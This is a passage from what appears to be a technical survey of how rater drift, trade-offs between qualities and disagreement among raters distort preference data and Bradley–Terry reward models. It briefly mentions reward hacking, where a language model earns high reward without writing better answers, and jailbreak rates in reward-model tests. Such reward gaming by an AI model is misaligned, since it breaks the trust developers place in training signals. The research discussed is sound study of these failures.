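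The record for 2023 is less reassuring, because the stronger model's share fell during the first months, at one point to 9.4 points below its May 2023 level. From December 2023 it stayed between 4.1 and 6.0 points below that level. The straight-line trend for the whole period doesn't show this fall, probably because so few of the votes date from 2023. Chen and colleagues point out that the early votes were few and covered a small set of models, so the fall may not reflect a general change. But a fall of this size would matter, because a drop from 71.5% to 66.5%, for example, shrinks the fitted score gap from 0.92 to 0.69.

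A flat average is also limited evidence against a shift in weights. If visitors came to value warmth more, the stronger model would gain votes in some pairs and lose them in others, and the average might not move. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such changes can cancel out in the pooled share. As the threshold rises, some comparisons also stop ending in a decisive vote, so the share stays flat only if those comparisons would have favoured the stronger model about as often as the ones that remain.

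### Prompts, serving and interface

Harder questions from visitors seem to explain little of the trend toward harsher votes. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for the prompt's language, whether it involved code or mathematics, and seven difficulty tags, the trend fell only from 1.71 to 1.63 points a month. It was 1.30 points a month among easy, single-turn English prompts, and it was positive in each of the seven most common languages.

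Unmeasured changes in the prompts could still contribute to the trend. To account for all of it, they would have to be 36 times as strong as the measured changes under the standard assumptions for this kind of check, or 2.7 times as strong under a much more pessimistic assumption. The log contains no text, so it can't be used to compare votes on identical prompts and answers. For prompts marked in the log as frequently repeated, the estimate was similar, at 1.61, but its standard error was 0.96, so it could be due to chance.

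A vendor can also change how a fixed model behaves by altering its instructions or settings. The trend was 1.41 for pairs of dated OpenAI and Anthropic models and 2.12 for pairs of models with public weights. A hidden change is less likely when both models' answers stayed about the same length, and the trend for those pairs was 1.16.

Arena's voting page also changed during this time, with 56 recorded code changes, 11 of them major. The trend is 2.61 points a month when measured only within the periods between major changes, and 1.03 when measured within the periods between all 56 changes. The size of the trend therefore depends a good deal on the method, but the direction is the same. On average, the jumps in the share at major changes were no larger than those at 36 comparison dates, all at least ten days from any major change.

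### Harsher voters and harsher newcomers

The same trend could appear if early visitors were enthusiasts and later ones sceptics. To test this, Chen and colleagues followed 24,508 voter identifiers that appeared over at least a month. Within the same identifier, "both are bad" rose by 1.90 points a month, and by 2.30 when they compared an identifier only with its own earlier votes on the same pair. The identifier comes from a network address, so it may sometimes cover a household or an office instead of one person.

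Newcomers also arrived with higher standards. Among identifiers' first recorded votes, the share of "both are bad" rose by 1.25 percentage points with each later month of arrival. A change in who visited the site may partly explain this, but it can't explain the rise within identifiers.

Chen and colleagues suggest that people judge an answer against the AI systems they have got used to. Seeing a strong model in the previous comparison didn't make the next vote harsher, so any such adjustment must happen slowly. The average model on Arena improved by 245 Elo points over the period, but so steadily that the study can't separate its effect from that of anything else that changed gradually. The study also can't show whether people raised their acceptance threshold or read more closely and noticed more flaws. The difference matters for Bradley–Terry because closer reading changes a comparison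 if one answer has more flaws to find.

The data end on 14 August 2024, more than two years before the paper appeared, so they can't show whether standards kept rising.

### Re-anchoring with fixed reference items

If a severity shift affects every item equally, developers can measure it on items that haven't changed and subtract it from the rest. Exam boards use a version of this method. *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking* describes a statewide test whose markers rescored the first year's answers before analysts put both years on one scale. Without the rescoring, a shift in the markers' severity could be mistaken for a change in the pupils' performance.

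Chen and colleagues tested the idea on 18 models that each had at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. For each model, they estimated the monthly drift from pairs that didn't include that model, then subtracted it from the votes on pairs that did. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models appeared to be getting significantly worse, and the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.40 points a month. After the correction, the average rise was 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant rise, and one had a significant fall.

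*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) applied a similar correction to each person separately. Participants rated research ideas in two waves, with one unchanged control idea in both. The researchers subtracted the change in a person's rating of the control from that person's later ratings of AI-generated ideas. This allows for different rates of drift, but using a single control idea makes each correction noisy. If someone happens to rate the control a point higher the second time, the correction takes a point off all their later ratings of AI-generated ideas.

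Both corrections assume that the shift is the same for every item, so they can't undo a change in weights, which raises the scores of some answers and lowers the scores of others.

### Comparisons, ties and accept-or-reject labels

The Arena results favour comparisons over absolute judgements when data collection takes a long time. Arena's model ratings imply that an average model from August 2024 would score about 78% against one from May 2023. But the site-wide share of "both are bad" votes barely changed, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024, so those votes alone don't show the improvement. A developer who pooled accept-or-reject labels from both dates would wrongly conclude that the two generations were about equally good. This would affect methods such as KTO, which train on such labels.

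Ratings can also drift upward. Chen and colleagues cite an online labour market where average feedback scores rose sharply without a matching rise in quality. Storing the date with each label makes it possible to check for drift in either direction.

Raters' severity can still affect a Bradley–Terry fit through ties. Developers often count ties, including "both are bad" votes, as half a win for each side. Suppose the stronger model wins 66.7% of decisive votes, and the share of decisive votes falls from 64% to 50% because visitors reject both answers more often. The stronger model's average score then falls from 0.607 to 0.584, and the fitted gap shrinks from 0.43 to 0.34, even though visitors' relative preferences haven't changed.

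Ordinary ties showed no trend on Arena, so leaving out only the "both are bad" votes would avoid most of the problem there. A site with a single tie button couldn't distinguish those votes from ordinary ties. Chen and colleagues recommend asking for both a forced choice and a separate judgement of acceptability in every comparison.

Removing severity doesn't by itself make comparisons more accurate than ratings. *The concurrent validity of comparative judgement outcomes compared with marks* reanalysed 20 sets of exam data and found that in 16 of them, decisions based on the original marks had higher validity than individual comparisons. But exam markers work from a detailed mark scheme, and many raters of language-model answers have nothing comparable.

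### Evidence that attribute weights change

The clearest change in how paid raters weighted different qualities came from their instructions. Ouyang and colleagues told InstructGPT's contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The team also revised the instructions during the project as it worked out what it wanted to measure. These changes were deliberate rather than drift in the raters' own standards, but they have the same effect on pooled labels.

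Some evidence suggests that people change their criteria without being told to. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes "criteria drift", in which developers kept revising their criteria as they graded a language model's outputs. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators of chatbot answers paid more attention to references in the second round, though they had no consistent way of judging the references' quality. Citations may have gained weight in their judgments, but the evidence is qualitative.

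People may also change their criteria in reaction to the examples they happen to see. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises this problem after finding that domain experts and lay users changed their criteria once they had read a model's outputs. If so, the change is closer to a context effect than to drift, and it might disappear with a different set of outputs.

A small study, *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026), allows a rough check of whether a rater's threshold or weights moved. Two of its authors labeled 1,000 uses of "rather than" in research papers as annoying or legitimate, in two batches on different days. The first annotator's rate of "annoying" labels for 2026 papers rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, while the second annotator's rate hardly changed, from 11.5% to 11.6%.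 Each annotator also saw 80 hidden repeats. The first gave the same label 67 times and the second 61 times.

The first annotator seems to have become less tolerant without changing what counted as annoying. Both annotators tended to dislike sentences that praised one option and disparaged the other, and this tendency did not detectably change between batches. The second annotator was more often annoyed by sentences with "we" as the subject, but only in the second batch. This annotator may have started giving weight to that feature, but the researchers tested many grammatical features, so the pattern could also be chance. The researchers had shuffled the items, so drift within a batch affected old and new papers alike.

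Language-model raters can change overnight when a developer updates the model or the prompt. *Who Drifted* (2026) reproduces both kinds of change. In one, a smaller model takes over the scoring. In the other, the model stays the same but gets a new prompt with instructions to save the top mark for flawless work, choose the lower mark when in doubt, and penalise every unsupported claim it notices. The last instruction could change comparisons as well as marks, because some answers make more unsupported claims than others.

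None of this shows how paid raters' attribute weights drift over months. Keswani and colleagues come closer, with evidence that some people change how they decide, but their study lasted only two weeks.

Developers could measure a weight shift by repeating fixed pairs of answers with known differences. In the worked example, if a pair differs by 1 on accuracy alone, raters' preference for the more accurate answer would fall from 73% to 60% between the two periods. If a pair differs by 1 on warmth alone, their preference for the warmer answer would rise from 73% to 77%. The first change would reach two standard errors with about 100 votes per period, and the second with about 1,100. Developers could easily miss a gradual change in weights if they collected only a handful of repeats.

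### Strained raters

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesise that long exposure to distressing material, combined with poor working conditions, could make raters prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. Raters who share an employer and a workload might all shift their weights in the same direction at once.

If a fraction $f$ of labels comes from raters in this state, and the state adds $\delta$ to the probability of preferring the comforting answer, the pooled probability becomes

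$$\bar p=p_0+f\delta$$

where $p_0$ is the probability without the strain. With $f=0.2$ and $\delta=0.15$, an even split becomes 53 to 47. More labels from the same mix of raters wouldn't remove this shift, even if every rater judged independently. The fitted reward would favour the comforting answer by 0.12, and with $\beta=0.1$ the next training stage would multiply its odds by about 3.3.

Correlation between raters is a separate problem, because their labels contain less independent information. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that labels from 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, contain only about as much information as 48 independent labels. All of these values are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for RLHF raters.

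The paper proposes a hypothesis and a plan to test it but reports no results. Its evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling. The most direct of its five predictions is that a rater's preference for validating answers grows with exposure, but testing this requires records that companies keep private.

The planned pilot would instead measure the emotional style of answers from three training stages of Tülu 3 8B, an open model. It would use 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and some neutral, with five answers to each. The pilot can test whether the measures of style work, but it can't show that strained human raters caused any pattern it finds, because GPT-4o rated new comparisons used to train the model.

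### Letting the score depend on time

A time-dependent Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a reward $r(x,y,t)$ that can change with the date of the label:

$$P_t(A\text{ beats }B)=\sigma\big(r(x,A,t)-r(x,B,t)\big)$$

Sports statisticians let the scores in a Bradley–Terry model change over time when a team's strength changes over a season. In reward learning, an answer's score can change because raters' standards change, even though the answer stays the same. The model has to limit how fast scores can change, because otherwise each date would have its own unrelated scores and too few labels to estimate them.

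Son and colleagues avoid modelling the whole history. Their method, non-stationary direct preference optimization (NS-DPO), estimates only the current reward and gives older labels less weight:

$$L(\pi)=-\sum_i\gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\log\sigma(h_i)$$

$T$ is the present, $t_i$ is the time step of label $i$, and $h_i$ is the same difference between log ratios as in the DPO loss. The discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and the method becomes ordinary DPO as $\gamma$ approaches 1. With $\gamma=0.95$, the newest labels have full weight, while labels 20 and 50 steps older have weights of 0.36 and 0.08.

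In the accuracy and warmth example, discounting would help, but not always enough. Suppose developers collect the same number of labels at each of 100 steps. The table shows the pooled probability that A beats B. The true current value is 0.401.

| Weights change | No discount | $\gamma=0.95$ | $\gamma=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| After step 50 | 0.566 | 0.425 | 0.403 |
| After step 80 | 0.665 | 0.518 | 0.441 |

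If raters' standards changed recently and the discount factor is $\gamma=0.95$, the fit still ranks A above B even though current raters prefer B. A smaller $\gamma$ corrects this but relies on fewer labels. If standards haven't changed, discounting 100 steps of labels at 0.95 gives estimates about as noisy as those from 39 undiscounted steps.

Son and colleagues also prove a limit on how much reward is lost by training on drifting data, assuming a simplified class of policies and a known bound on the total drift. The limit shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of labels, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for standard methods without drift. Halving the limit therefore takes 16 times as many labels instead of 4 times as many.

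### How well NS-DPO works

Son and colleagues tested NS-DPO by training Llama 2 7B on data with simulated drift. In one experiment, the reward model PairRM labelled the earlier comparisons and another, ArmoRM, labelled the later ones. In a second, the labels switched from a helpfulness score to a safety score, either suddenly or gradually. In a third, survey opinions moved gradually from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. The tests measured how often the trained model's implicit reward agreed with the newest preferences.

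NS-DPO beat ordinary DPO by up to about 20 percentage points when the switch came late and the two scores gave opposite labels to most of the comparisons. It led by over 10 points when the move from helpfulness to safety was gradual. In the survey experiment, it scored above 60%, compared with about 55% for the methods that did not account for time. Training with ordinary DPO on prompts that included the date hardly helped.

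In the experiment with two reward models, the two methods performed about equally when no more than 70% of the comparisons had conflicting labels. They also matched when there was no drift, so discounting lost too little information to make a noticeable difference with 10,000 training comparisons.

These results show that discounting works when drift is severe, but they don't show that human raters drift enough to need it. Switching between reward models and keeping mostly the comparisons on which they disagree is a far larger change than any researchers have measured in people. In the helpfulness and safety experiments, Son and colleagues also set $\gamma$ using the date of the switch. A developer wouldn't normally know that date and would have to choose $\gamma$ by testing on recent labels.

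NS-DPO treats the newest preferences as the ones to follow. This makes sense if users' needs have changed, but not if the newest raters are less careful or under strain, because discounting would then give the worst labels the most influence. It also discounts all old labels equally, even on questions where nobody's preferences have changed.

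## Trade-offs between several qualities in one score

One answer may be accurate but cold, and another friendly but vague. A single score can still represent both accuracy and tone if every rater combines them by the same fixed formula. Suppose accuracy counts double and tone counts once. An answer with accuracy 3 and tone 1 then scores 7, and an answer with accuracy 2 and tone 2 scores 6. Under Bradley–Terry, the log odds that a rater prefers the first answer are the difference in scores, which is 1.

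For any one prompt, the formula that combines qualities into a score must be the same for every rater and every pair of answers, and the amount of noise must not depend on which qualities differ. The formula can differ between prompts, because raters only compare answers to the same prompt, and it need not be a weighted sum. These conditions fail when weights change over time, or when raters count the qualities on which each answer is better, find trade-offs hard or disagree about what matters.

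### A rater who counts qualities

Suppose a rater scores three answers on accuracy, clarity and tone, and prefers whichever answer wins on more of the three.

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Suppose a rater prefers whichever of two responses is better on at least two of three qualities. Response A beats B on accuracy and clarity, B beats C on accuracy and tone, and C beats A on clarity and tone, so the rater's preferences form a cycle even though the quality scores never change. If the rater follows this rule 80% of the time, the log odds around the cycle add up to 4.16, but the Bradley–Terry model requires them to add up to zero. If each quality is scored from 1 to 3 and the rater instead adds the scores, counting accuracy twice, then A, B and C get 9, 8 and 7, and no cycle can occur.

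This is a Condorcet cycle with qualities in place of voters. Raheja and Pochhi also argue that preferences become intransitive when different attributes dominate different comparisons. If the answers' rankings on the three qualities were random and independent of each other, 1 in 18 sets of three answers would produce such a cycle, the same rate as with three independent raters. The rate is probably lower for real answers, because an answer that does well on one quality often does well on others.

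### Why trade-offs make choices noisier

Even a rater with fixed weights may find some comparisons harder than others. The choice is easy if one answer is slightly more accurate and otherwise the same. If it is much more accurate but also much ruder, the rater has to weigh a large advantage against a large disadvantage, and the choice is less reliable.

Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, turn this idea into a formula. Their chooser receives a noisy signal about which option is better, and the signal is clearer when the options involve less of a trade-off. Write $U$ for an answer's overall value, $q_{A,k}$ for its score on quality $k$ and $w_k$ for the weight of that quality. Then

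$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=G\!\left(\frac{U(A)-U(B)}{\sum_k |w_k(q_{A,k}-q_{B,k})|}\right)$$

where $G$ is a rising curve. The numerator is the overall gap in value. The denominator adds up the gaps on each quality without letting advantages and disadvantages cancel. The ratio is 1 if A is at least as good on every quality and better on at least one, and it approaches 0 as the advantages and disadvantages balance.

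For illustration, suppose $G$ is a straight line, $0.5+0.45\times\text{ratio}$, so raters make mistakes 5% of the time even when there is no trade-off. Three pairs with the same overall gap then get very different votes:

| A's lead on accuracy | A's lead on warmth | Overall gap | Ratio | A wins | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 95% | 2.94 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 1/3 | 65% | 0.62 |
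| 5 | −4 | 1 | 1/9 | 55% | 0.20 |

Fitting Bradley–Terry would make the first gap almost 15 times the third. In terms of Xing's attention model, trade-offs are one reason the multiplier on the quality gap can differ between pairs.

Spreading the differences over more qualities also makes a comparison harder. In an example with three equally weighted qualities, Shubatt and Yang compare an option scored (10, 7, 9) with one scored (3, 15, 5). Replacing the first option with (3, 14, 9) keeps its total at 26 but removes the difference on the first quality. The ratio rises from 0.16 to 0.6, and with the straight-line $G$ the better option's share rises from 57% to 77%.

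A fitted reward can rank answers in the wrong order when raters' choices are noisier on some pairs than on others. For example, three answers with accuracy and warmth of (5, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 3) have total values of 5, 4 and 3. Raters choose the first over the second 95% of the time, the second over the third 56% and the first over the third 61%. The majority favours the better answer in every pair, but Bradley–Terry, fitted to equal numbers of votes on each pair, scores the third answer 0.31 above the second. This happens because the second answer is obviously worse than the first and loses to it almost every time, while the third loses to the first less often because the two are harder to compare.

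Shubatt and Yang tested their formula on large sets of choices between lotteries, between payments at different dates, and between goods with several attributes whose value the experimenters had fixed. People were 15 percentage points more likely to change their answer when the most complex choices were repeated than when the simplest were. They also took longer, felt less certain and made more errors when the trade-offs were sharper. Near-ties in value and differences between people couldn't fully explain these patterns. The model explained 70% of the predictable variation in choices between the multi-attribute goods, and over 90% for lotteries and delayed payments.

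These experiments used options described by a few numbers, so they don't show how large the effect is for written answers. The formula also treats every comparison without a trade-off as equally easy, whether one answer corrects a single typo or twenty factual errors, though Shubatt and Yang acknowledge that some advantages are easier to see than others.

Quan (2024), in *DMoERM*, divided 200 pairs of mostly Chinese texts into two groups. For the first group, three raters gave only an overall preference. For the second, they scored five qualities, such as readability and logic, before giving an overall preference. The raters agreed more often on single qualities than on overall preference in the first group. They also agreed more often on overall preference when they had scored the qualities first. With about 100 pairs per group, the size of this improvement is uncertain, but the results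 suggest that part of the disagreement in preference data comes from how raters combine qualities rather than how they perceive them.

### Raters who want different things

Now suppose each rater applies fixed weights without difficulty, but the weights differ from rater to rater. A user asks how to combine two medicines. Answer A gives full instructions, and answer B gives fewer details and more warnings. Half the raters care mainly about helpfulness and score A 3 points above B. The other half care mainly about avoiding harm and score A 1 point below B.

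The average gap is 1 in A's favour, but the pooled share of votes is

$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(3)+\tfrac12\,\sigma(-1)=0.61$$

which corresponds to a gap of only 0.45. If the first group came to feel twice as strongly, with a gap of 6, A's share would rise only to 63%. Once a rater is nearly certain to choose A, a stronger preference adds almost nothing to the vote.

A majority with a mild preference can outvote a minority with a strong one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises students on paying for college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American subsidy for poorer students. Suppose 80% of users score an answer that mentions the grant 1 point lower than one that doesn't, and the other 20% score it 6 points higher. On average, the answer that mentions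 the grant scores 0.4 points higher, but users choose it only 41% of the time, so the reward model learns to penalise mentioning the grant.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples include who the rater is, what instructions they received and even the day. The reward model receives only the prompt and the answer, so it has to combine choices made in different contexts into one score.

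### The pooled fit follows the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if raters compare every pair of answers equally often, the combined Bradley–Terry score ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders them by their average share of wins.

The proof is short. Write $p(a,b)$ for the share of raters who prefer $a$ to $b$, and $\hat s_a$ for the fitted score. Maximum likelihood makes each answer's predicted wins equal its actual wins:

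$$\sum_{b}\sigma(\hat s_a-\hat s_b)=\sum_{b}p(a,b)$$

If we count an answer's comparison with itself as half a win on both sides of the equation, the left-hand side becomes the same increasing function of $\hat s_a$ for every answer, so the answer with more wins must have the higher score.

Suppose 55% of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often the answer in each row beats the answer in each column.

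| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 0.55 | 0 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 0.725 | 0.53 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 0.225 | −0.99 |

Raters prefer A to B 55% of the time and A to C equally often, but B has the highest fitted score because it wins every comparison with C. The model predicts that raters prefer B to A 63% of the time, but they do so only 45% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, the next training stage would multiply the odds of writing B rather than A by about 200. If C is removed from the data, A's fitted score is 0.20 higher than B's.

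B is a reasonable winner, since every rater ranks it first or second, while 45% of raters rank A last. But whether A or B scores higher depends on how often a third answer appears in the data, and developers rarely set that frequency with this effect in mind.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that DPO ranks answers by a Borda count that weights each rival by how often it appears. The same holds for a separate reward model. In the example, if A and B appear equally often, B ranks first only if C makes up more than a tenth of the sampled answers. Collecting more labels wouldn't remove this dependence on frequency.

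To see how often this would matter for real differences of opinion, Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much each group of respondents valued each option, then calculated Borda counts under different sampling frequencies. Changing the frequencies altered the ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top option for 136. In half the cases where the ranking could change, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability from one option to another was enough to change it.

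Shirali and colleagues took 5,101 people's answers to a question about how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, and grouped the respondents by political leaning. With uniform sampling, the Borda count ranked the third of the four options first, though it was only the second or third choice of each group. Averaging the groups' estimated rewards put the fourth option, "not at all likely", first. Nobody compared the options in pairs, so both rankings depend on a model of the respondents' choices, but the groups' answers did differ.

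Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild technical conditions, the pooled fit still ranks answers by their average reward if the variation caused by hidden context is independent between answers and has the same distribution for each. Random inattention might produce variation like this, but a conflict over values usually doesn't, because a rater who dislikes one risky answer will tend to dislike the others too.

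### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset contains a conflict of this kind by design. Raters chose the more helpful and honest answer in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a language model into giving a harmful answer. The jailbreak rate below is the share of these prompts for which the reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. Helpfulness accuracy is how often the reward model agreed with raters on ordinary helpfulness comparisons.

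| Reward model | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpful | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmless | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categories | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categories, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

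The reward model trained on both sets of labels was worse at helpfulness than the first model and much worse at resisting jailbreaks than the second. It still scored the harmful answer higher on a quarter of the jailbreak prompts.

The last four rows use distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. One version predicts a mean and a spread, fitted with Thurstone's law for uncorrelated impressions with unequal noise. The other predicts a probability for each of several fixed scores. The cautious variants rank answers by the bottom 1% of their predicted range, so an answer that does well under some labels and badly under others gets a low score.

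Caution cut the jailbreak rate from 25.1% with the single-score model to 13.4%, but lowered helpfulness accuracy by two points. The method also detected the conflict without knowing which instruction each rater had followed. In the mean-and-spread version, the answer's text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the combined set.

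However, a wide range doesn't identify the cause of the disagreement. The method also treats the scores of the two answers as independent draws, even though one rater with one set of priorities judges both. Using the bottom of the range favours the raters who object most, which is sensible for instructions that could cause injury but less so for a joke that a few people dislike.

### Why anonymous pairs hide the mix of weights

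If developers knew how raters' weights were distributed, they could choose how to combine them. Most preference datasets don't contain enough information to work this out. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, give a short proof for datasets with one comparison per rater. Suppose half the raters have weights $w$ and the other half have exactly opposite weights, $-w$. If $d$ is the difference in qualities between two answers, the pooled share is

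$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(w\cdot d)+\tfrac12\,\sigma(-w\cdot d)=\tfrac12$$

for every pair of answers. A bitterly divided population therefore produces the same data as one in which nobody has any preference. This holds for any $w$ and any number of raters. The same cancellation can occur within part of a population, so an opposed 20% and 20% look like 40% who don't care.

Asking each rater to choose among three answers can distinguish raters with opposed preferences from indifferent ones. Suppose the answers have formality −1, 0 and 1, and half the raters put a weight of 3 on formality while the other half put −3. Votes on any pair of answers split evenly. When raters choose among all three, the formal and informal answers get about 48% each and the middle one gets 5%. Indifferent raters would give each answer a third. Chidambaram and colleagues draw on an earlier result in economics that such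 choices identify the whole distribution of weights, given enough variety in the answers. They also report that training on three-way choices worked better than training on pairs.

This solution relies on each rater following Luce's rule when choosing from a list. Similar answers and decoys can break that rule, and if raters tended to pick the middle option, a divided population would look less divided.

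Another option is to keep asking about pairs but record more about each choice. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) separates three explanations for a split vote: raters have lasting differences, individual raters waver, or raters see no meaningful difference and pick at random because they must choose. In the earlier example of a 60–40 vote, 80% of raters might see a tie and split evenly, while the other 20% all prefer A.

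Repeating pairs can reveal the lasting differences, and letting raters abstain can reveal the ties. Saravanan and colleagues prove that separating all three explanations requires both. Their simulations used 512 ordinary votes on each pair, and up to 64 repeats and 64 votes with an option to abstain. Only the combination reliably showed whether to average away the noise, tailor answers to different users or ask for more information. Few training sets have nearly that many votes on one pair, so developers would have to pool information across similar pairs.

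Response times might help estimate the average weights even if each rater labels only one pair. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) models choosing as a process in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold. Choices alone reveal only the product of the threshold and the strength of preference, so a cautious rater with weak preferences can look like a hasty one with strong preferences. With response times added, the estimate of the average weights approaches the true value as the data grows, if this model is right. For written answers, reading time would again make response times less informative.

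### Separate scores for each quality

A more direct remedy is to score each quality separately, then combine the scores. Quan did this for five kinds of task, including roleplay, chitchat and writing. For roleplay, a language model labelled pairs of answers on six qualities, such as empathy and richness of content. Quan trained a separate adaptation of the reward model on each quality, then used human preferences to train a small network that combines their outputs.

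Each of the six models predicted labels for its own quality with 80% to 86% accuracy. These labels were easier to predict because Quan kept only those that stayed the same when the two answers swapped places. The combined model predicted overall human preferences 68% of the time, up from 56% before this training. Part of that gain could come from extra data, because the final stage used the 40% of human labels that Quan had held back. But the complete system, which also chose a different reward model for each kind of task, beat other methods trained on the same dataset by 6 to 8 percentage points.

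The small network learns whatever combination best predicts the pooled human preferences. If raters disagree about the weights, the final score is still a compromise between them, and the Borda result applies. However, separate scores let a developer see the score for each quality and change how the scores are combined without collecting every label again.

Scoring each quality separately can also lose information. *JudgmentBench* (2026) tested overall comparisons against scores on rubrics written by legal experts. It used outputs deliberately made to differ in quality, and the overall comparisons recovered these differences more accurately and in less time than the rubric scores. About three quarters of the comparisons on individual rubric criteria were ties. A rubric can miss much of what distinguishes two pieces of legal work, such as how well they handle unusual cases, but a rater comparing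 them overall can take it into account.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, therefore train both kinds of score together. One network reads the answer, one output gives an overall reward $r$, and another gives a list of quality scores $R$, such as correctness, coherence and verbosity. The loss adds the Bradley–Terry loss to the squared error on the quality scores $\mathbf q$ in the data:

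$$L=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[\|R(x,y)-\mathbf q\|^2\right]$$

The two terms can use different prompts and answers. This is useful because overall comparisons are much easier to collect than detailed quality scores.

The researchers tested whether training one reward model jointly on overall preference and individual qualities reduces reward hacking, in which a language model learns to get a high reward without writing better answers. They trained reward models on one set of prompts, used them on another, and measured true quality with a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model. The joint reward gave better results than any of the baselines, both for training a language model and for choosing the best of up to 405 answers. Averaging the scores of two separately trained models, one for overall preference and one for individual qualities,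 worked worse for choosing answers than using the overall model alone, because the model for individual qualities was too weak. Joint training also let a 7-billion-parameter model outperform a 70-billion-parameter baseline trained on the same data about individual qualities.

The overall reward worked about as well alone as when averaged with the quality scores, so most of the benefit seems to come from what the shared network learns about answers rather than from how the scores are combined. Joint training is therefore a promising way to make the reward more robust, but it doesn't help with conflicting weights, because the overall output is still a Bradley–Terry score fitted to pooled choices. The judge in these tests also gave only a single score.

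### Learning a rater's weights

If the dataset records which labels came from the same rater, developers can estimate how raters differ. Chidambaram and colleagues assume a limited number of rater types and train a language model for each. Their method alternates between estimating each rater's type and retraining the models on labels weighted by those estimates. Suppose there are two equally common types, and each of a rater's choices is twice as likely under the first. After one label, the odds are 2 to 1 that the rater belongs to the first type, and after five they are 32 to 1. Real choices are less clear-cut, so developers would usually need more labels.

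Shirali and colleagues aim for a single language model that maximises the average reward across types. They show that even two linked labels per rater allow a partial correction to DPO, because the links reveal how much raters' preferences vary. A full correction is possible if a rater of every type judges every pair, but it uses only the pairs on which they all agree. For the medicine answers, where one type scores A 3 points higher and the other 1 point lower, the odds of a unanimous choice are

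$$\frac{\sigma(3)\,\sigma(-1)}{\sigma(-3)\,\sigma(1)}=e^{3-1}=7.4$$

to 1 in favour of A. The log odds are 2, the sum of the two gaps, so dividing by the number of types gives the correct average of 1. But the two types disagree 71% of the time, and the method discards all of those comparisons. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any method that trains the language model directly on such comparisons and reaches the right answer must discard them too.

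Shirali and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF prompts with three simulated annotator types, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. A reward model trained on anonymous labels agreed with the true average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, compared with 93.9% for one trained on unanimous labels. For DPO, the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. The gain is modest, especially since the simulation kept sampling labels until all three types agreed, which would be expensive with people. As a more practical alternative, they suggest fitting a reward model for each type, averaging the rewards, and using the result to relabel the data.

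Fitting a model for each type of rater doesn't help with a new rater who matches none of them. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, instead train a transformer to infer the weight a person gives each quality from a few example comparisons, without further training. They found that a simple transformer stays biased even with unlimited examples.

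The bias arises because choices saturate as a rater's weight on a quality grows. Suppose each pair differs by 1 on a single quality, and code a choice of the better answer as 1 and the worse one as −1. The average choice is 0.46 for a rater with weight 1, 0.76 for weight 2 and 0.96 for weight 4. The transformer in the proof multiplies this average by a fixed number. If that number gives the correct weight for the first rater, the estimates for the other two are 1.65 and 2.09 instead of 2 and 4.

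Sun and colleagues conclude that binary labels can't support this kind of adaptation, even with more expressive transformers, but their proof covers only a one-layer transformer with a fixed linear rule for reading out the weights. If a rater follows Bradley–Terry and the qualities are known, ordinary logistic regression on enough varied choices recovers the weights, including in this example. The result is still relevant for small sets of examples and simple networks. Adding response times removed the bias in theory, and Sun and colleagues report substantial improvements on simulated and human decision data. This approach has yet to be shown to work for people comparing long answers.

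### Where the choice of weights is a value judgement

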